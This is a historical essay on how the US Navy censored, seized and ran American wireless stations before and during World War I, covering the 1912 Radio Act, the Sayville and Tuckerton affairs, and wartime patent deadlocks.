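# The US Navy's control of wireless in World War I and the founding of RCA

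## Wireless technology, companies and law before the war

When the United States entered World War I in April 1917, the US Navy took over or closed the country's private radio stations. It then tried to keep control of radio permanently, but Congress refused. In 1919 naval officers helped the electrical manufacturer General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a private company that bought the American business of the British-controlled Marconi company. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has revived the question of whether a private firm that the state helped create can be trusted with a national purpose.

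At the time, most people called radio "wireless", and operators used it mainly to send Morse code between two points, from ship to shore or across an ocean in place of a telegraph cable. Public broadcasting began only after RCA was founded. The dispute over who should control wireless began before the war, and it was shaped by a change in technology, British power over the world's cables, and a 1912 law.

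### Spark and continuous waves

The first transmitters used sparks. A high voltage built up across a gap until a spark jumped it, and the discharge sent out a burst of radio waves. In *The Continuous Wave*, Aitken (1985) compares the burst to the note of a struck bell, which starts loud and quickly fades. Operators sent Morse code by breaking a rapid string of these bursts into long and short groups.

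The fading caused the trouble, because a wave that dies away is a sum of many steady waves of different frequencies, and the faster it dies, the wider the range of frequencies. Engineers measured the fading by the logarithmic decrement, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the height of one swing and the height of the next. The Radio Act of 1912 (U.S. Congress, 1912) set a ceiling of 0.2, at which each swing is about 82 per cent as high as the one before and most of the energy falls in a band roughly 0.2/π, or 6 per cent, as wide as the nominal frequency. At a wavelength of 600 metres (500 kilohertz), which the act required ships to be able to use, a transmitter at the legal limit therefore spread most of its energy over about 32 kilohertz, while hand-sent Morse on a steady wave needs a few hundred hertz at most.

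Spark stations drowned out their neighbours and lost range because they spread their power over frequencies that the intended receiver did not pick up. Their signals were also too noisy to carry speech. A continuous wave, steady and on one frequency, would solve these problems, but in 1900 nobody could generate one with useful power, and spark equipment was still improving every year. By 1914 engineers had found three ways to generate continuous waves with enough power to be useful.

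General Electric made alternators, rotating generators like those in power stations but built to produce current that alternated tens of thousands of times a second. The inventor Reginald Fessenden asked the company for one in 1900, and its engineer Ernst Alexanderson designed the machines that later bore his name. The largest in 1914 produced only 2 kilowatts, though the company was building a 50-kilowatt model at its shops in Schenectady, New York. Alternators were big and expensive, which limited them to long-distance work.

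The arc transmitter came from Denmark, where Valdemar Poulsen patented it in 1903. It keeps an electric arc burning in a gas that contains hydrogen and connects the arc to a tuned circuit. The voltage across an arc falls as the current through it rises, which lets the arc continually supply energy to the circuit's oscillation so that it doesn't fade. Cyril Elwell bought the American rights in 1909, and the Federal Telegraph Company of California grew out of his venture. By 1914 Federal had designed a 100-kilowatt arc for the Navy's station at Darien in the Panama Canal Zone. According to Aitken, nobody outside the United States then knew how to build arcs of even 60 kilowatts.

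Lee de Forest's triode, which he invented in 1906, was a glass bulb containing three electrodes, in which a small voltage on one controlled a larger current between the other two. It could therefore detect or amplify a weak signal. With part of its output fed back to its input, it could also oscillate and generate continuous waves. Triode transmitters had barely left the laboratory in 1914, and the device was first important in receivers. An unbroken continuous wave makes no sound in an ordinary receiver's headphones, but mixing it with a locally generated wave of nearly the same frequency produces an audible tone at the difference between the two frequencies. Fessenden had devised this method, called heterodyne reception, but lacked a good local generator. The triode supplied one, and Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, counts the result as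 the first satisfactory way of receiving continuous waves.

Few people saw the triode's value. Federal prosecutors charged De Forest and his associates with stock fraud and, according to Howeth, described the tube as "a strange device like an incandescent lamp" that had proved worthless. The court cleared De Forest and sent two of the associates to prison. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) considered the tube valuable enough to pay $50,000 in 1913 for the right to use it as a telephone amplifier. This was an early step towards the divided patent rights that later deadlocked the tube's manufacture.

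### Why a country with cables wanted radio

Messages between continents went by undersea telegraph cable, and by 1914 British firms owned most of the cables. Their position was hard to challenge for several reasons. British capital controlled the sources of gutta-percha, a natural plastic from Malaya and Borneo that was then the only good insulation for undersea cables. The largest and most experienced cable manufacturer was also British, and it shared owners with the gutta-percha supply and the main group of cable companies. In many places those companies held exclusive landing rights, which prevented competitors from bringing cables ashore. Britain's geography also helped, because most traffic between North America and Europe passed through Britain or its possessions.

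The owner of a relay point could read, delay or stop any message that passed through it. In peacetime this mattered little to American merchants as long as their telegrams arrived. The Allies cut most of Germany's cables within hours of the declaration of war in 1914, and British censors examined the traffic of neutral countries, including the United States. American merchants complained that the censors held up their messages or passed them to British competitors. Newcomb Carlton of Western Union, the American telegraph company, told a Senate subcommittee after the war that British naval intelligence collected the sacks of cablegrams from his London offices every day, kept them overnight and returned them unopened, as a formality. Aitken wonders whether Carlton himself believed this. The British denied commercial spying, and proof was hard to find. But Walter Rogers, President Wilson's adviser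 on communications, pointed out that a rival could profit just from knowing that two firms were exchanging messages, even if the contents stayed secret.

Wireless offered an alternative to the cables. No one could cut it, it needed no landing rights in a third country, and a station on the Atlantic coast might reach Europe without passing through London. But unlike cables, it let anyone with a receiver listen in, so governments had to put anything confidential into code. In 1914, all but a few stations had a maximum range of a few hundred miles, and no American company offered a dependable commercial link with Europe. Hopes of independence from the cables therefore depended on high-powered continuous-wave transmitters and on a non-British company running them.

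### The companies and the Navy in 1914

The United States was badly placed on that second point. Its largest wireless operator, the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi), was an affiliate of Marconi's Wireless Telegraph Company in London (British Marconi). *From Free Privilege to Regulation* (Kruse, 2002) reports that British Marconi held at least 57 per cent of American Marconi's stock in 1905.

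American Marconi owed much of its dominance to the collapse of a rival. Of the 188 American merchant ships that carried wireless around 1908, only 83 were under contract to American Marconi. The company with the most shore stations was American De Forest, whose promoter, Abraham White, built them largely to impress buyers of its stock. White folded the business into a new firm, United Wireless, in 1906 and lost control of it the next year to Christopher Columbus Wilson, who sold stock even more recklessly. Wilson was convicted of fraud in 1910 and went to prison. In 1912 a court found that United Wireless had infringed Marconi's patents, and the company went bankrupt. British Marconi bought what was left and, as Howeth records, gave it to its American affiliate. By 1914 American Marconi had a near monopoly on commercial ship-to-shore traffic.

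The Marconi companies had won their position with spark transmitters and stayed with them. They neither owned a high-powered continuous-wave transmitter nor were developing one. British Marconi acquired rights to Poulsen's arc in 1914 but did nothing with them. To keep their place in long-distance work, the companies would have to invent a continuous-wave transmitter of that power or reach an agreement with someone who had one.

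Neither of the obvious American challengers to Marconi, Federal Telegraph and General Electric, was in a position to compete with it across the Atlantic. Federal Telegraph had the arc transmitter and used it to run a fairly reliable night service between San Francisco and Hawaii. General Electric had the alternator, but it made equipment and did not carry messages.

Part of the blame for this belongs to the Navy, which ran the other large wireless network in the country. It had a chain of coastal stations, and in 1913 it commissioned a powerful one at Arlington, Virginia, the only naval station that could reach about 1,000 miles. The Navy was also the industry's most important American customer, but a poor one. It spread its orders over many small suppliers, and its coastal stations took business from private operators by carrying ships' messages for free. It also showed little respect for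 patents. Kruse describes how it kept buying a receiver of Fessenden's design from the De Forest company even after a court ruled in 1905 that the company was infringing his patent. In Aitken's judgement, steadier buying might have saved Fessenden's firm and made it a strong American competitor to Marconi. Germany had created its own competitor in 1903, when the Kaiser ordered two German manufacturers to merge their wireless businesses into Telefunken. The American Navy disliked depending on a foreign company, but before 1912 it did very little to develop a domestic one.

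### The Navy's early case for control

European governments already ran the telegraph and telephone, and wireless fell under the same authority, so their navies did not need to campaign over it. In the United States private companies ran both, so the Navy had to ask Congress for powers that European navies had from the start.

The Navy began asking in 1902, and interference was the first reason it gave. With spark transmitters, one strong station could make every other station for miles around useless, by accident or out of malice. By the end of 1903 private companies had built, begun or chosen sites for 75 stations, and the Army and the Weather Bureau were putting up their own. The Navy gave up two good sites near San Francisco, one because the Army insisted on having it and the other because the Department of Agriculture had already built a station there. The Navy also argued that a fleet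 out of sight of land had no substitute for wireless, while an army or a weather station could fall back on wires.

The Navy also objected to Marconi's business practices. The company's shore stations refused messages from ships that carried other makers' equipment, so shipowners who wanted to use those stations had to lease from Marconi. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, sailing home from a visit to the United States, tried to send President Roosevelt a message of thanks, but the Marconi station at Nantucket refused it because his liner carried a German set. The prince complained to his brother, the Kaiser, and Germany called the conference that led to the first international rules on wireless. American naval officers feared that rights once granted to such a company would be hard to take back, and the head of the Navy's Bureau of Equipment urged the government to regulate wireless before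 private interests became entrenched.

In these years the Navy wanted less control over wireless than it later demanded. In a 1904 letter, its General Board, the senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy, argued that the Navy should run all the government's coastal stations. But the board advised against letting a military branch directly control an industry of such growing commercial use, and proposed that the civilian Department of Commerce and Labor supervise the private companies. A board that Roosevelt appointed that summer recommended much the same division, and he approved it on 29 July. Some officers wanted more. The chief of the Bureau of Equipment had already suggested that the government might take over the entire coastal service, and in 1911 Lieutenant Commander David Todd, head of the Navy's radio division, said it would be better if the Navy provided every shore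 station that dealt with ships. Howeth, who reprints the 1904 letter, was a retired Navy captain and tells the story from the service's side.

### The Radio Act of 1912

For years the companies kept Congress from acting. "There is no law, nor order," Todd complained in the same speech of 1911, and indeed anybody could put up a station of any power on any wavelength. Diplomatic embarrassment did most to overcome the companies' resistance. The Senate had never ratified the international convention of 1906, which obliged coastal stations to exchange messages with ships whatever their equipment, and the other signatories withdrew their invitation to the United States for the next conference. The Senate ratified the convention in April 1912, and the country then needed a statute to carry it out. Howeth shows that a Senate committee had reported out the radio bill before the *Titanic* sank that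 month. The sinking, which popular accounts credit for the law, ensured the bill's passage.

The act became law on 13 August 1912. Anyone who transmitted across state lines or abroad, except government stations, now needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. The technical rules favoured the Navy. Private stations had to keep their normal wavelengths out of the band between 600 and 1,600 metres. Where they could not avoid interfering with a naval or military station, they had to stay silent for the first 15 minutes of every hour. Shore stations open to the public had to exchange messages with all ships, whatever make of set they carried, which settled the old grievance over Marconi's refusal to communicate with ships using rival equipment. The act did not give the Navy authority over private stations in peacetime.

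Two provisions in section 2 shaped what followed. In one, the U.S. Congress required every licence to state that the President could act against stations "in time of war or public peril or disaster". He could close any station and have its apparatus removed, or he could authorize any department of the government to use or control it, "upon just compensation to the owners". Because the clause was in the licence, every owner accepted it as a condition of operating. Its broad wording covers emergencies short of war, leaves "public peril" undefined, and does not specify which department should take charge or when the stations must be returned. It is also unclear whether owners could claim compensation if the President only closed their stations, since the compensation phrase comes at the end of the sentence and may apply only to use and control. The clause does not authorize the government to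 take ownership, so a President could control the industry under it only while the emergency lasted and would need a new law to keep it.

The other provision limited licences to American citizens and companies "incorporated under the laws of some State or Territory". (The act put Puerto Ricans and companies incorporated there on the same footing.) The licence had to record who owned the station, but the owner's shareholders could live anywhere. American Marconi therefore qualified, however much of its stock was held in London. Officials also had little room to refuse such a company, because in October 1912 the Attorney General advised the Secretary of Commerce and Labor that Congress had not meant to give him discretion over granting licences. The rule was equally open to German capital. The Atlantic Communication Company, which by 1914 was building a transatlantic station at Sayville on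 Long Island, had an American board of directors, but Howeth says that Telefunken dictated everything the company did.

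## Control of foreign-owned stations while America was neutral, 1914–1917

Because the 1912 act let foreign-owned companies hold licences, Britain and Germany both had friendly wireless stations on American soil when they went to war in August 1914. American Marconi's shore stations dealt mainly with ships, but German firms had interests in two high-powered stations that could reach Europe, at Sayville on Long Island and Tuckerton in New Jersey. The United States was neutral, and letting either side direct warships from the American coast would have undermined that neutrality. Over the next year, President Wilson's government first banned certain messages, then began reading all messages, and finally took over the running of the two high-powered stations.

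### The neutrality order of 5 August 1914

Wilson's order barred every radio station under American jurisdiction from sending, or receiving for delivery, messages "of an unneutral nature", and from doing any belligerent an "unneutral service". He defined neither phrase and left enforcement to the Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels. In the text printed in *Wilson's Proclamation* (The Wireless Age, 1914), Wilson cites "authority vested in me" but names no statute. When America entered the war, he relied expressly on the 1912 act in Executive Order No. 2585 (1917). To use the act's emergency clause in 1914, he would have had to argue that a European war was a time of "war or public peril" for the United States.

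Daniels supplied the missing definition when he told the navy yards to send officers to nearby stations as censors. The censors were to treat any message about the operations, equipment or personnel of a belligerent's forces as unneutral. They were also to stop all messages in code or cipher between American stations and a belligerent's ship or shore stations, unless an American official was the sender or recipient. A censor could demand a version he could read. If he was still in doubt, he had to hold the message and telegraph Washington. Howeth lists censors at five stations, including Sayville and American Marconi's at Siasconset, on Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. On the Pacific coast, stations near San Francisco picked up two messages between German warships and the German consul around 12 August. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the British Embassy* records that the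 naval commandant stopped both.

The ban on code applied to all belligerents but hurt Germany far more. Britain could still send coded telegrams over its own cables, which Wilson's order did not cover, while Germany had lost its cables. In 1915 Hugo Gernsback, editor of the magazine *Electrical Experimenter*, defended treating wireless differently from cables, arguing that wireless was far easier to intercept. The Appendix's *The Invention of Wireless Cryptography*, an essay on the Sayville affair, quotes him.

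The government soon softened the ban. Bryan (1914), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)*, proposed interim terms for Sayville on 21 August that let senders use cipher if they disclosed the contents in confidence to an American official. On 3 September he and Wilson offered all the belligerents similar terms, allowing them to use code if they gave the censors their code books.

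### The closing of Siasconset

Every operating company except American Marconi accepted the censors. Its president and general counsel, John W. Griggs, a former US Attorney General, telegraphed Daniels on 12 August to ask what law allowed a naval officer to stop the company's messages. Daniels offered to discuss the question before the Attorney General. Griggs replied that Daniels had cited no law to discuss, and instead sent a written argument, which The Wireless Age printed in *The Censorship of Messages* (1914).

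Griggs first argued that no statute, treaty or rule of international law prevented a private company from communicating with a country at war. Congress had regulated wireless in detail only two years earlier without adding such a ban. Americans could legally sell weapons to the belligerents, and the cable companies dealt with them every day. Griggs conceded that the case would be different for a station run by a belligerent from American soil, a description that fitted Sayville better than Siasconset.

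He then argued that even if some messages were illegal, the Navy had no authority to inspect every message beforehand. The government could prosecute a newspaper for criminal libel, but it couldn't put a censor in every newspaper office to prevent libel. He objected that a censor did the work of a judge without hearing the parties, and that there was no appeal from the censor's mistakes.

The dispute reached a critical point on 2 September. HMS *Suffolk*, a British cruiser, sent Siasconset a message for a private individual in New York, asking him to bring supplies and newspapers to a point off Sandy Hook at eleven the next morning. The station forwarded it without referring it to the censor, who sent a copy to Washington. The message asked only for provisions, but they were for a warship just outside New York harbour. The Navy demanded an explanation the same day and threatened to close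 the station.

In his reply of 9 September, printed by The Wireless Age in *The Censorship Situation* (1914), Griggs argued that international conventions obliged the station to forward the message and that the 1912 act gave the Department of Commerce, not the Navy, supervision over wireless. Only Commerce, he held, could close a station, by revoking its licence. The act also made it a crime to disclose a message to outsiders unless a court or "other competent authority" required it, so the company risked prosecution whenever it let a censor read one. Griggs did not mention the act's emergency clause, which Wilson had not invoked but which weakened the claim that only Commerce could act.

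American Marconi asked a federal court to stop the Navy from interfering with its stations. The court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction and the company did not appeal, so the case never settled whether the censorship was legal. On 24 September the Navy Department ordered its censor to close Siasconset. Howeth says one reason was the company's failure to explain the *Suffolk* message, but he also summarises Griggs's letter, which gave an explanation that the Navy rejected. According to a newspaper report, *Marconi Station Closed by U.S*, the company moved the station's business to South Wellfleet on Cape Cod, so the closure did it less harm than it might have.

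The Navy let Siasconset reopen on 16 January 1915. By then, White notes in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*, American Marconi had agreed to follow the naval regulations. Relations improved quickly. In December 1915, the head of the Navy's radio service asked the companies to encourage their operators to enrol for wartime service, and American Marconi supported the idea wholeheartedly.

The company's Honolulu station was treated more leniently. In October 1914 it sent a message reporting that a German warship, the *Geier*, was in port. Japan was at war with Germany, and newspapers reported that Japanese warships were speeding towards Hawaii. The government ordered the station to close, then withdrew the order when the company apologised, according to the newspaper reports in *U.S. Orders Closing of Honolulu Marconi Station, 1914* (2014). If those reports are right, Howeth is wrong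 to say that no commercial company violated neutrality after the *Suffolk* case. The position of an enemy warship was surely more useful to a belligerent than a grocery order, which suggests that the Navy punished Siasconset mostly because the company refused to accept its authority.

### Tuckerton and Sayville under naval control

Germany needed a coded link with its embassy in Washington, and wireless was the only direct one left. In *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*, Gerard (1914) passed on the German Foreign Office's case for keeping the two stations open. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade belligerents to build stations on neutral soil for communicating with their forces, but the Foreign Office replied that no belligerent had built these two, that they were open to the public, and that the German government had no connection with either.

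Wilson decided that the American government would operate a station itself. On 5 September he signed a second order, included in the State Department's *Control over wireless telegraphy*, on government control of high-powered stations. RallyPoint's *Early Years of Navy Intercept on the East Coast*, a brief later account, dates the Navy's takeover of Tuckerton to 9 September.

The German Foreign Office said that Tuckerton belonged to a German company, Homag, which also owned the station at Eilvese in Germany. The Navy let Homag maintain Tuckerton and paid the company's certified expenses, but held the remaining revenue in trust until the rightful owner was established. Any shore station in Europe could in theory exchange messages with Tuckerton, but only Eilvese did. Between 27 October 1914 and 30 June 1915, Tuckerton sent 13,789 paid messages, about 56 a day, and earned a net income of $38,929.47,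 or $2.82 a message.

For most of this time the Navy left Sayville in its owners' hands, with censors on the premises. The Atlantic Communication Company owned the station, and according to the Foreign Office, Telefunken had a "part interest" in the company. In April 1915 the newspaper article *German Wireless Power Trebled* reported that Sayville had raised its power from 35 to 100 kilowatts and was carrying most of the German government's official messages to Washington. The British Embassy complained to the State Department in June. It said that the new machinery had come from Germany through Holland since the war began, and that officers employed by the German government had come over to supervise the work. The embassy inferred from this that the German government had an interest in the plant, whatever Berlin said about ownership.

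The Navy took over Sayville on 9 July 1915, according to Howeth, or on 8 July, according to QST's *Wireless Censorship* (1917). It ran the station on the same terms as Tuckerton, except that the revenue went to the owners, because nobody disputed who owned Sayville. The owners kept the accounts and sent the Navy copies of every message and accounting form.

RallyPoint quotes the stated reason for the takeover as "majority of stock owned by a belligerent", though the Germans had admitted only a "part interest". The same reason might have applied to American Marconi, if British shareholders still held the majority they had held in 1905, yet the Navy left that company to run its own stations. German-owned stations were a more obvious problem because they were Germany's main link across the Atlantic.

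The Navy had gained this control without new legislation. A passage quoted in Radio Broadcast, a magazine of the 1920s, urged Congress to give the government proper powers over such stations and warned that inaction "may seriously embarrass the Government at some future time". When the United States entered the war, the official responsible for enemy property seized both stations, and the Navy kept running them.

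### How a message passed through Tuckerton

The State Department sent the Navy's rules for Tuckerton to foreign embassies on 22 September 1914 in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Representatives of Foreign Governments* (1914). A New York merchant writing to a buyer in Hamburg, for example, could send at most 25 words. The address took up at least four and the signature at least two, which left no more than 19 for the text. He had to write in plain language and explain any unusual terms. He paid the whole cost in advance, including Tuckerton's charge of 25 cents a word, and bore the risk of non-delivery.

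If the merchant wrote in German, he had to supply an English translation, and the censor had to satisfy himself that it was genuine. The censor then checked that the message was neutral and paraphrased it where necessary, because changing the words could destroy a prearranged code in which, say, a phrase about a shipment stood for something else. The station could send the message only after the censor had countersigned it. Government messages went first, and the rest went in order of arrival. Incoming messages needed the same checks and a countersignature before delivery.

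Embassies, unlike private customers, could use code, but they had to give the Americans the key. In *The Counselor for the Department of State to the Counselor*, Lansing told the German Embassy to send the key and the plain English text to the State Department, which would pass them to Tuckerton. The Navy promised to keep the code books and all messages confidential, and it employed only American citizens at the station.

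These checks worked only if the sender supplied the correct key and the station transmitted exactly what the censor had approved. The Navy controlled the Tuckerton station, so it could make sure that approved messages were sent unchanged, but Sayville's owners controlled the transmitter there until July 1915.

### Whether Sayville sent orders to submarines

Accusations against Sayville began in the first weeks of the war. *Wireless Violation Charged* (1914), in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*, relayed a claim from Canada that a military station there had heard Sayville sending German code to Colombia while an American naval censor was on the premises. By July 1915 the newspaper was relaying charges, in *Sayville Wireless* (1915), that the German ambassador had given the Americans a false translation of his code and hidden messages in fake requests to repeat transmissions. The gravest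 charge was that Sayville had sent coded orders to submarines.

Sayville's new equipment made secret signalling possible. Operators typed a message on a keyboard that punched it onto paper tape, and an automatic transmitter sent it from the tape at up to 150 words a minute, too fast for an ordinary listener to follow. The censor saw only the written text, so an extra dot, a longer gap or a repeated word in the transmission could have carried a second message without his knowledge.

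Charles Apgar, an amateur in Westfield, New Jersey, had found a way to record wireless signals on wax phonograph cylinders, which let him replay them slowly and write down what a station had sent. In June 1915 the government enlisted him to record the Sayville station. He began at eleven each night and worked for two or three hours. The next morning he gave a transcript to William Flynn, the chief of the Secret Service, for comparison with the messages the censors had approved.

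Karl Frank, who managed Sayville, said making such recordings was physically impossible. He was wrong, but he had an innocent explanation for the repetitions that had aroused suspicion. Before the station raised its power, static often blotted out parts of a transmission, so operators sent messages several times to let the receiving station fill the gaps.

The Appendix says that the recordings exposed instructions to submarines, as well as messages from Germany that Sayville had not properly registered. But it quotes no such instruction, and the coding methods it describes are guesses made at the time. The original cylinders are lost, and only samples survive, in a recording of a 1934 broadcast. By one later account, the Secret Service needed four months to decode the messages. If so, the government took over the station before it knew what they meant. *Electrical Experimenter*, the magazine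 that publicised Apgar's work, was more cautious. In an exchange with Frank that Radio-Craft reprinted in *Sayville Once More* (1941), it claimed only "sufficient circumstantial evidence" that the managers "probably had some knowledge" of what the irregular messages meant.

Other accusations are weaker still. The *Providence Journal* said its own secret receiver had picked up evidence against the German Embassy. As relayed in Dominion's *Hun Duplicity in America* (1915), those charges concerned a plot against Canadian bridges and attempts to start strikes, not submarines. In 2004 the *Journal* itself described much of its wartime editor's reporting on German espionage as a fraud, and said British intelligence had used him to plant stories. A popular book published near the end of the war claimed that Sayville had impersonated the British Admiralty and lured the liner *Lusitania* towards the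 submarine that sank her in May 1915. The book relied on facts that it said the British government had not made public.

Howeth does not mention Sayville sending orders to submarines. He also reports that investigators followed up rumours of secret wireless stations all over the country and found none. His silence about submarine orders is weaker evidence that there were none because he also omits the Honolulu case, but the accusers never produced a decoded order to a submarine. The stronger case against Sayville is that its owners could have evaded the censors, and that Apgar's recordings gave officials grounds to suspect that they had.

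The recordings probably influenced the takeover, which came within weeks. The Henry Ford's *Homemade Audion Control Box, Used by Charles Apgar, 1915* credits Apgar with convincing the government to seize the station, which it wrongly places in New Jersey. But Britain's complaint about the new transmitter had reached Washington in the same month, and American feeling against Germany had hardened after 128 Americans died on the *Lusitania*. The government therefore had reason to want control of Sayville even if every message Apgar recorded was innocent.

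## The seizure of April 1917 and the Navy's wartime network

Once the United States was at war, the government could take over a station without suspecting its owners of anything. Congress declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, and the same day Wilson signed an order that put every private radio station in the country at the Navy's disposal. A week earlier, Daniels had drafted a letter, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), asking for a new law under which the government would also buy most private stations and run them in peacetime. He marked the letter "Do not send", and Wilson relied on existing law.

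### The two executive orders

Wilson opened *Executive Order 2585* (1917) by explaining that the government needed to operate some stations and close others to fight the war. He cited as his authority the Radio Act of 1912, whose emergency clause now clearly applied.

The order then divided stations by their use to the Navy. The government would take over those "required for naval communications" and control them "to the exclusion of any other control or use", so owners could not carry on business alongside the Navy. This applied regardless of nationality, and American-owned Federal Telegraph lost its stations just as the Germans did. Stations that the Navy did not need "may be closed", which allowed it to leave some open.

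Wilson delegated enforcement to Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, who was to take such action as "to him may appear necessary" and so decided which stations the Navy required. Wilson gave him no list of stations or criteria for choosing them, and gave no role to the Department of Commerce, which issued the licences. He also set no date for returning the stations and made no provision for payment, so owners had to rely on the 1912 act for compensation.

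On 16 April Daniels closed all sending and receiving stations that the government did not operate, including amateur stations. Owners had to lower and seal their antennas and pack away their apparatus, and the Navy threatened to confiscate it if they disobeyed. But Wilson's order had mentioned only closing stations, not removing equipment.

Wilson reissued the order on 30 April as Executive Order 2605A. According to an editor's note to *Executive Order Assuming Control of Radio Communication* (1918), in the *American Journal of International Law*, he now cited the Constitution and the declaration of war as well as the 1912 act, and added nine words to the end of the paragraph on closing stations. The government's Monthly Catalog entry, *Radio stations*, indicates that the added words dealt with removing apparatus from closed stations.

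The 1912 act already allowed removal, so the broader legal authority of the President's war powers may have been the more useful change. Those powers covered receivers too, whereas it was doubtful whether he could use the act against someone who owned just a receiver, because only transmitters needed a licence.

Wilson also gave the Navy control of submarine cables, the other route for overseas messages. *Executive Order 2604* (1917), dated 28 April, put Daniels in charge of the rules for cable messages and gave the Secretary of War the same power over telegraph and telephone lines.

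### How many stations the Navy took

The usual figure for the commercial stations that the Navy "took over and operated" is 59. It comes from *The United States Naval Communication Service* (Bryant, 1919), a lecture Bryant gave as the service's acting director. The count excludes private stations that the Navy closed. The Navy had 55 stations of its own in January 1917, and Bryant said it built another 67 during the war.

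In December 1918 the New York Herald, in *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War*, gave different numbers because it counted stations the Navy owned. It reported that recent purchases had raised the total from 58 to 111, and that 16 commercial shore stations remained in other hands. The Navy had bought all the shore stations of Federal Telegraph and American Marconi except four high-powered Marconi ones. Those four, plus Sayville, Tuckerton and the 53 purchases, make 59, which may reconcile the two counts. But neither source lists the stations, so the match could be a coincidence. The Herald's starting figure of 58 also seems to leave out most of the 67 new stations.

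*Radio Telegraphy*, a chapter in the Navy's engineering history of the war, lists only eight private stations among those that mattered most for long-distance work. Federal Telegraph and American Marconi owned three each, and the Navy was already running the other two, Sayville and Tuckerton.

### Running the network

Before 1912 the Navy had good individual stations but no system for using them together. By the time of the war it had grouped them into Atlantic, Pacific and Philippine divisions, each with its own districts. Daniels could write one message in Washington, each office would relay it to the next, and acknowledgements would return by the same route. AT&T helped the Navy rehearse in May 1916 by connecting its stations in the continental United States to a telephone switchboard in Washington. The company marked the equipment so that it could restore the connections within 24 hours,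 and the connections were ready when war came.

A ship at sea gave away its position whenever it transmitted, so the Navy had merchant ships stay silent except in emergencies. Shore stations instead sent out warnings and orders, each on a known wavelength, without waiting for a reply. Merchant ships listened to designated stations at set hours, while warships listened all day. According to Howeth, the Americans learned this broadcast method from the British.

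The method needed a trained operator on every ship. The Navy had only 1,031 operators in January 1917, and during the war it trained about 7,000 more, most of them at Harvard. Navy headquarters handled about 125,000 messages in the year before the war and about a million, slightly longer on average, in the year to April 1919.

The Navy also tried to locate German submarines by their signals. Its "radio compass" was a coil of wire on a rotating frame. The signal faded out when the coil stood at right angles to the incoming waves, which gave the direction of the transmitter. Bearings from two or more stations gave its position. *Radio Telegraphy* records that the Navy chose sites for compass stations on shore only in June 1918 and finished none before the armistice. Bryant credited these stations with frightening submarines off the American coast into radio silence that year, but the submarines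 may have gone quiet for some other reason.

Some of the intelligence came from copies the Navy had kept of messages that Sayville and Tuckerton sent while America was neutral. The Herald reported that officials searched these messages for German property to confiscate. One message led to ships worth $10 million. The Navy had promised in 1914 to keep Tuckerton's messages confidential, but the paper told the story as a success. Its article appeared on the day a House committee opened hearings on permanent naval control.

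### Transatlantic traffic and New Brunswick

The Allies wanted wireless as a reserve in case German submarines cut the Atlantic cables. In October 1917 their officers agreed that the Americans would transmit from Sayville, Tuckerton, New Brunswick in New Jersey, and a new station at Annapolis in Maryland. None of the three existing stations could reach Europe reliably at every hour and season. In the other direction, only Lyons, in France, had a satisfactory signal. At first the European stations sent for part of the day and the Americans for the rest. Winter weather then wrecked the antennas at nearly all the American stations, and the Navy relied mainly on Tuckerton until July 1918.

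Receiving was just as hard, especially in summer, when signals from Europe weakened and static grew. At Belmar, New Jersey, naval engineers tried antennas buried in the ground and laid under water. They had more success at Otter Cliffs, a site near Bar Harbor, Maine, with remarkably little static. The station's loop antennas received signals from Europe clearly but picked up almost nothing from the south-west, where the worst static came from.

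In July 1918 the Navy moved control of all the transmitters to a single site in Washington. By the armistice the American stations could send several thousand words an hour while others received. Bryant believed the system could have carried all the government's transatlantic traffic, but it never had to because the cables did not fail altogether.

The Navy used arc transmitters for its own long-distance stations and kept making them more powerful. Annapolis opened in September 1918 with about 500 kilowatts. The Navy was also building a station near Bordeaux with two 1,000-kilowatt arcs, but did not test it until 1920. Yet *Radio Telegraphy* calls New Brunswick, which used an Alexanderson alternator, the best wartime station.

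The New Brunswick station belonged to American Marconi and was already getting new equipment when the Navy took it over. A 50-kilowatt General Electric alternator, installed temporarily in 1917, carried transatlantic traffic that winter. A permanent 200-kilowatt alternator replaced it in September 1918 and ran almost continuously from then on. By the end of the war, the Navy had abandoned spark transmitters for long-distance work.

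Engineers could also make the alternator carry speech by varying the strength of its steady wave to follow a voice. In tests, listeners aboard the *George Washington*, the ship that carried Wilson to and from the peace conference, heard New Brunswick from the harbour at Brest, 3,200 miles away. Two-way conversation worked at 1,300 miles. These results made the alternator valuable to anyone who wanted a transatlantic business after the war, and the Navy did not control its patents.

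### Patents and standard equipment

A modern radio set needed inventions that belonged to rival companies. Lieutenant Commander Edwin Loftin, who later chaired a government board on radio patents, said in 1919 that none of the Navy's suppliers owned enough basic patents to build a complete transmitter or receiver without infringing someone else's. The triode, a three-element vacuum tube, was the worst case. American Marconi owned John Ambrose Fleming's patent on the two-element tube, and in September 1916 a court ruled that De Forest's triode infringed it. The court also upheld De Forest's claim that Marconi had infringed his triode patent. Neither company could then legally make triodes without the other's consent.

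The government worked around this deadlock in stages, and for most of the war its suppliers had less protection than they believed. Under an act of 1910, the owner of a patent that the government used without a licence could sue it for "reasonable compensation" in the Court of Claims. In 1915 American Marconi instead sued to stop one of the Navy's suppliers, Emil Simon. The trial judge dismissed the case. A *Dissenting Opinion* in the later appeal explains his reasoning that the 1910 act had made the government a licensee, so a company building equipment for it did not infringe. An appeal court agreed, and other manufacturers began supplying sets to Navy designs that used whatever inventions worked best.

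On 4 March 1918 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Companies that had infringed patents at the Navy's request were now liable for damages, and they threatened to stop production. On 29 March Franklin D. Roosevelt, acting Secretary of the Navy, sent the De Forest company what became known as the "Farragut letter", in which the government accepted certain responsibilities for patent claims. He was prepared to send similar letters to other suppliers.

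A promise to pay damages could not prevent a court from ordering a factory to stop work. Roosevelt warned Congress of this danger in April, according to Chappell and Kenyon's *Patent Costs of Military Procurement in Wartime*. Congress responded on 1 July 1918, four months before the armistice, with an act that barred patent owners from suing a government supplier, whether for damages or to halt production. They could sue only the government, for their "reasonable and entire compensation". In effect this was a compulsory licence, because owners could claim payment for the use of an invention but could no longer refuse it.

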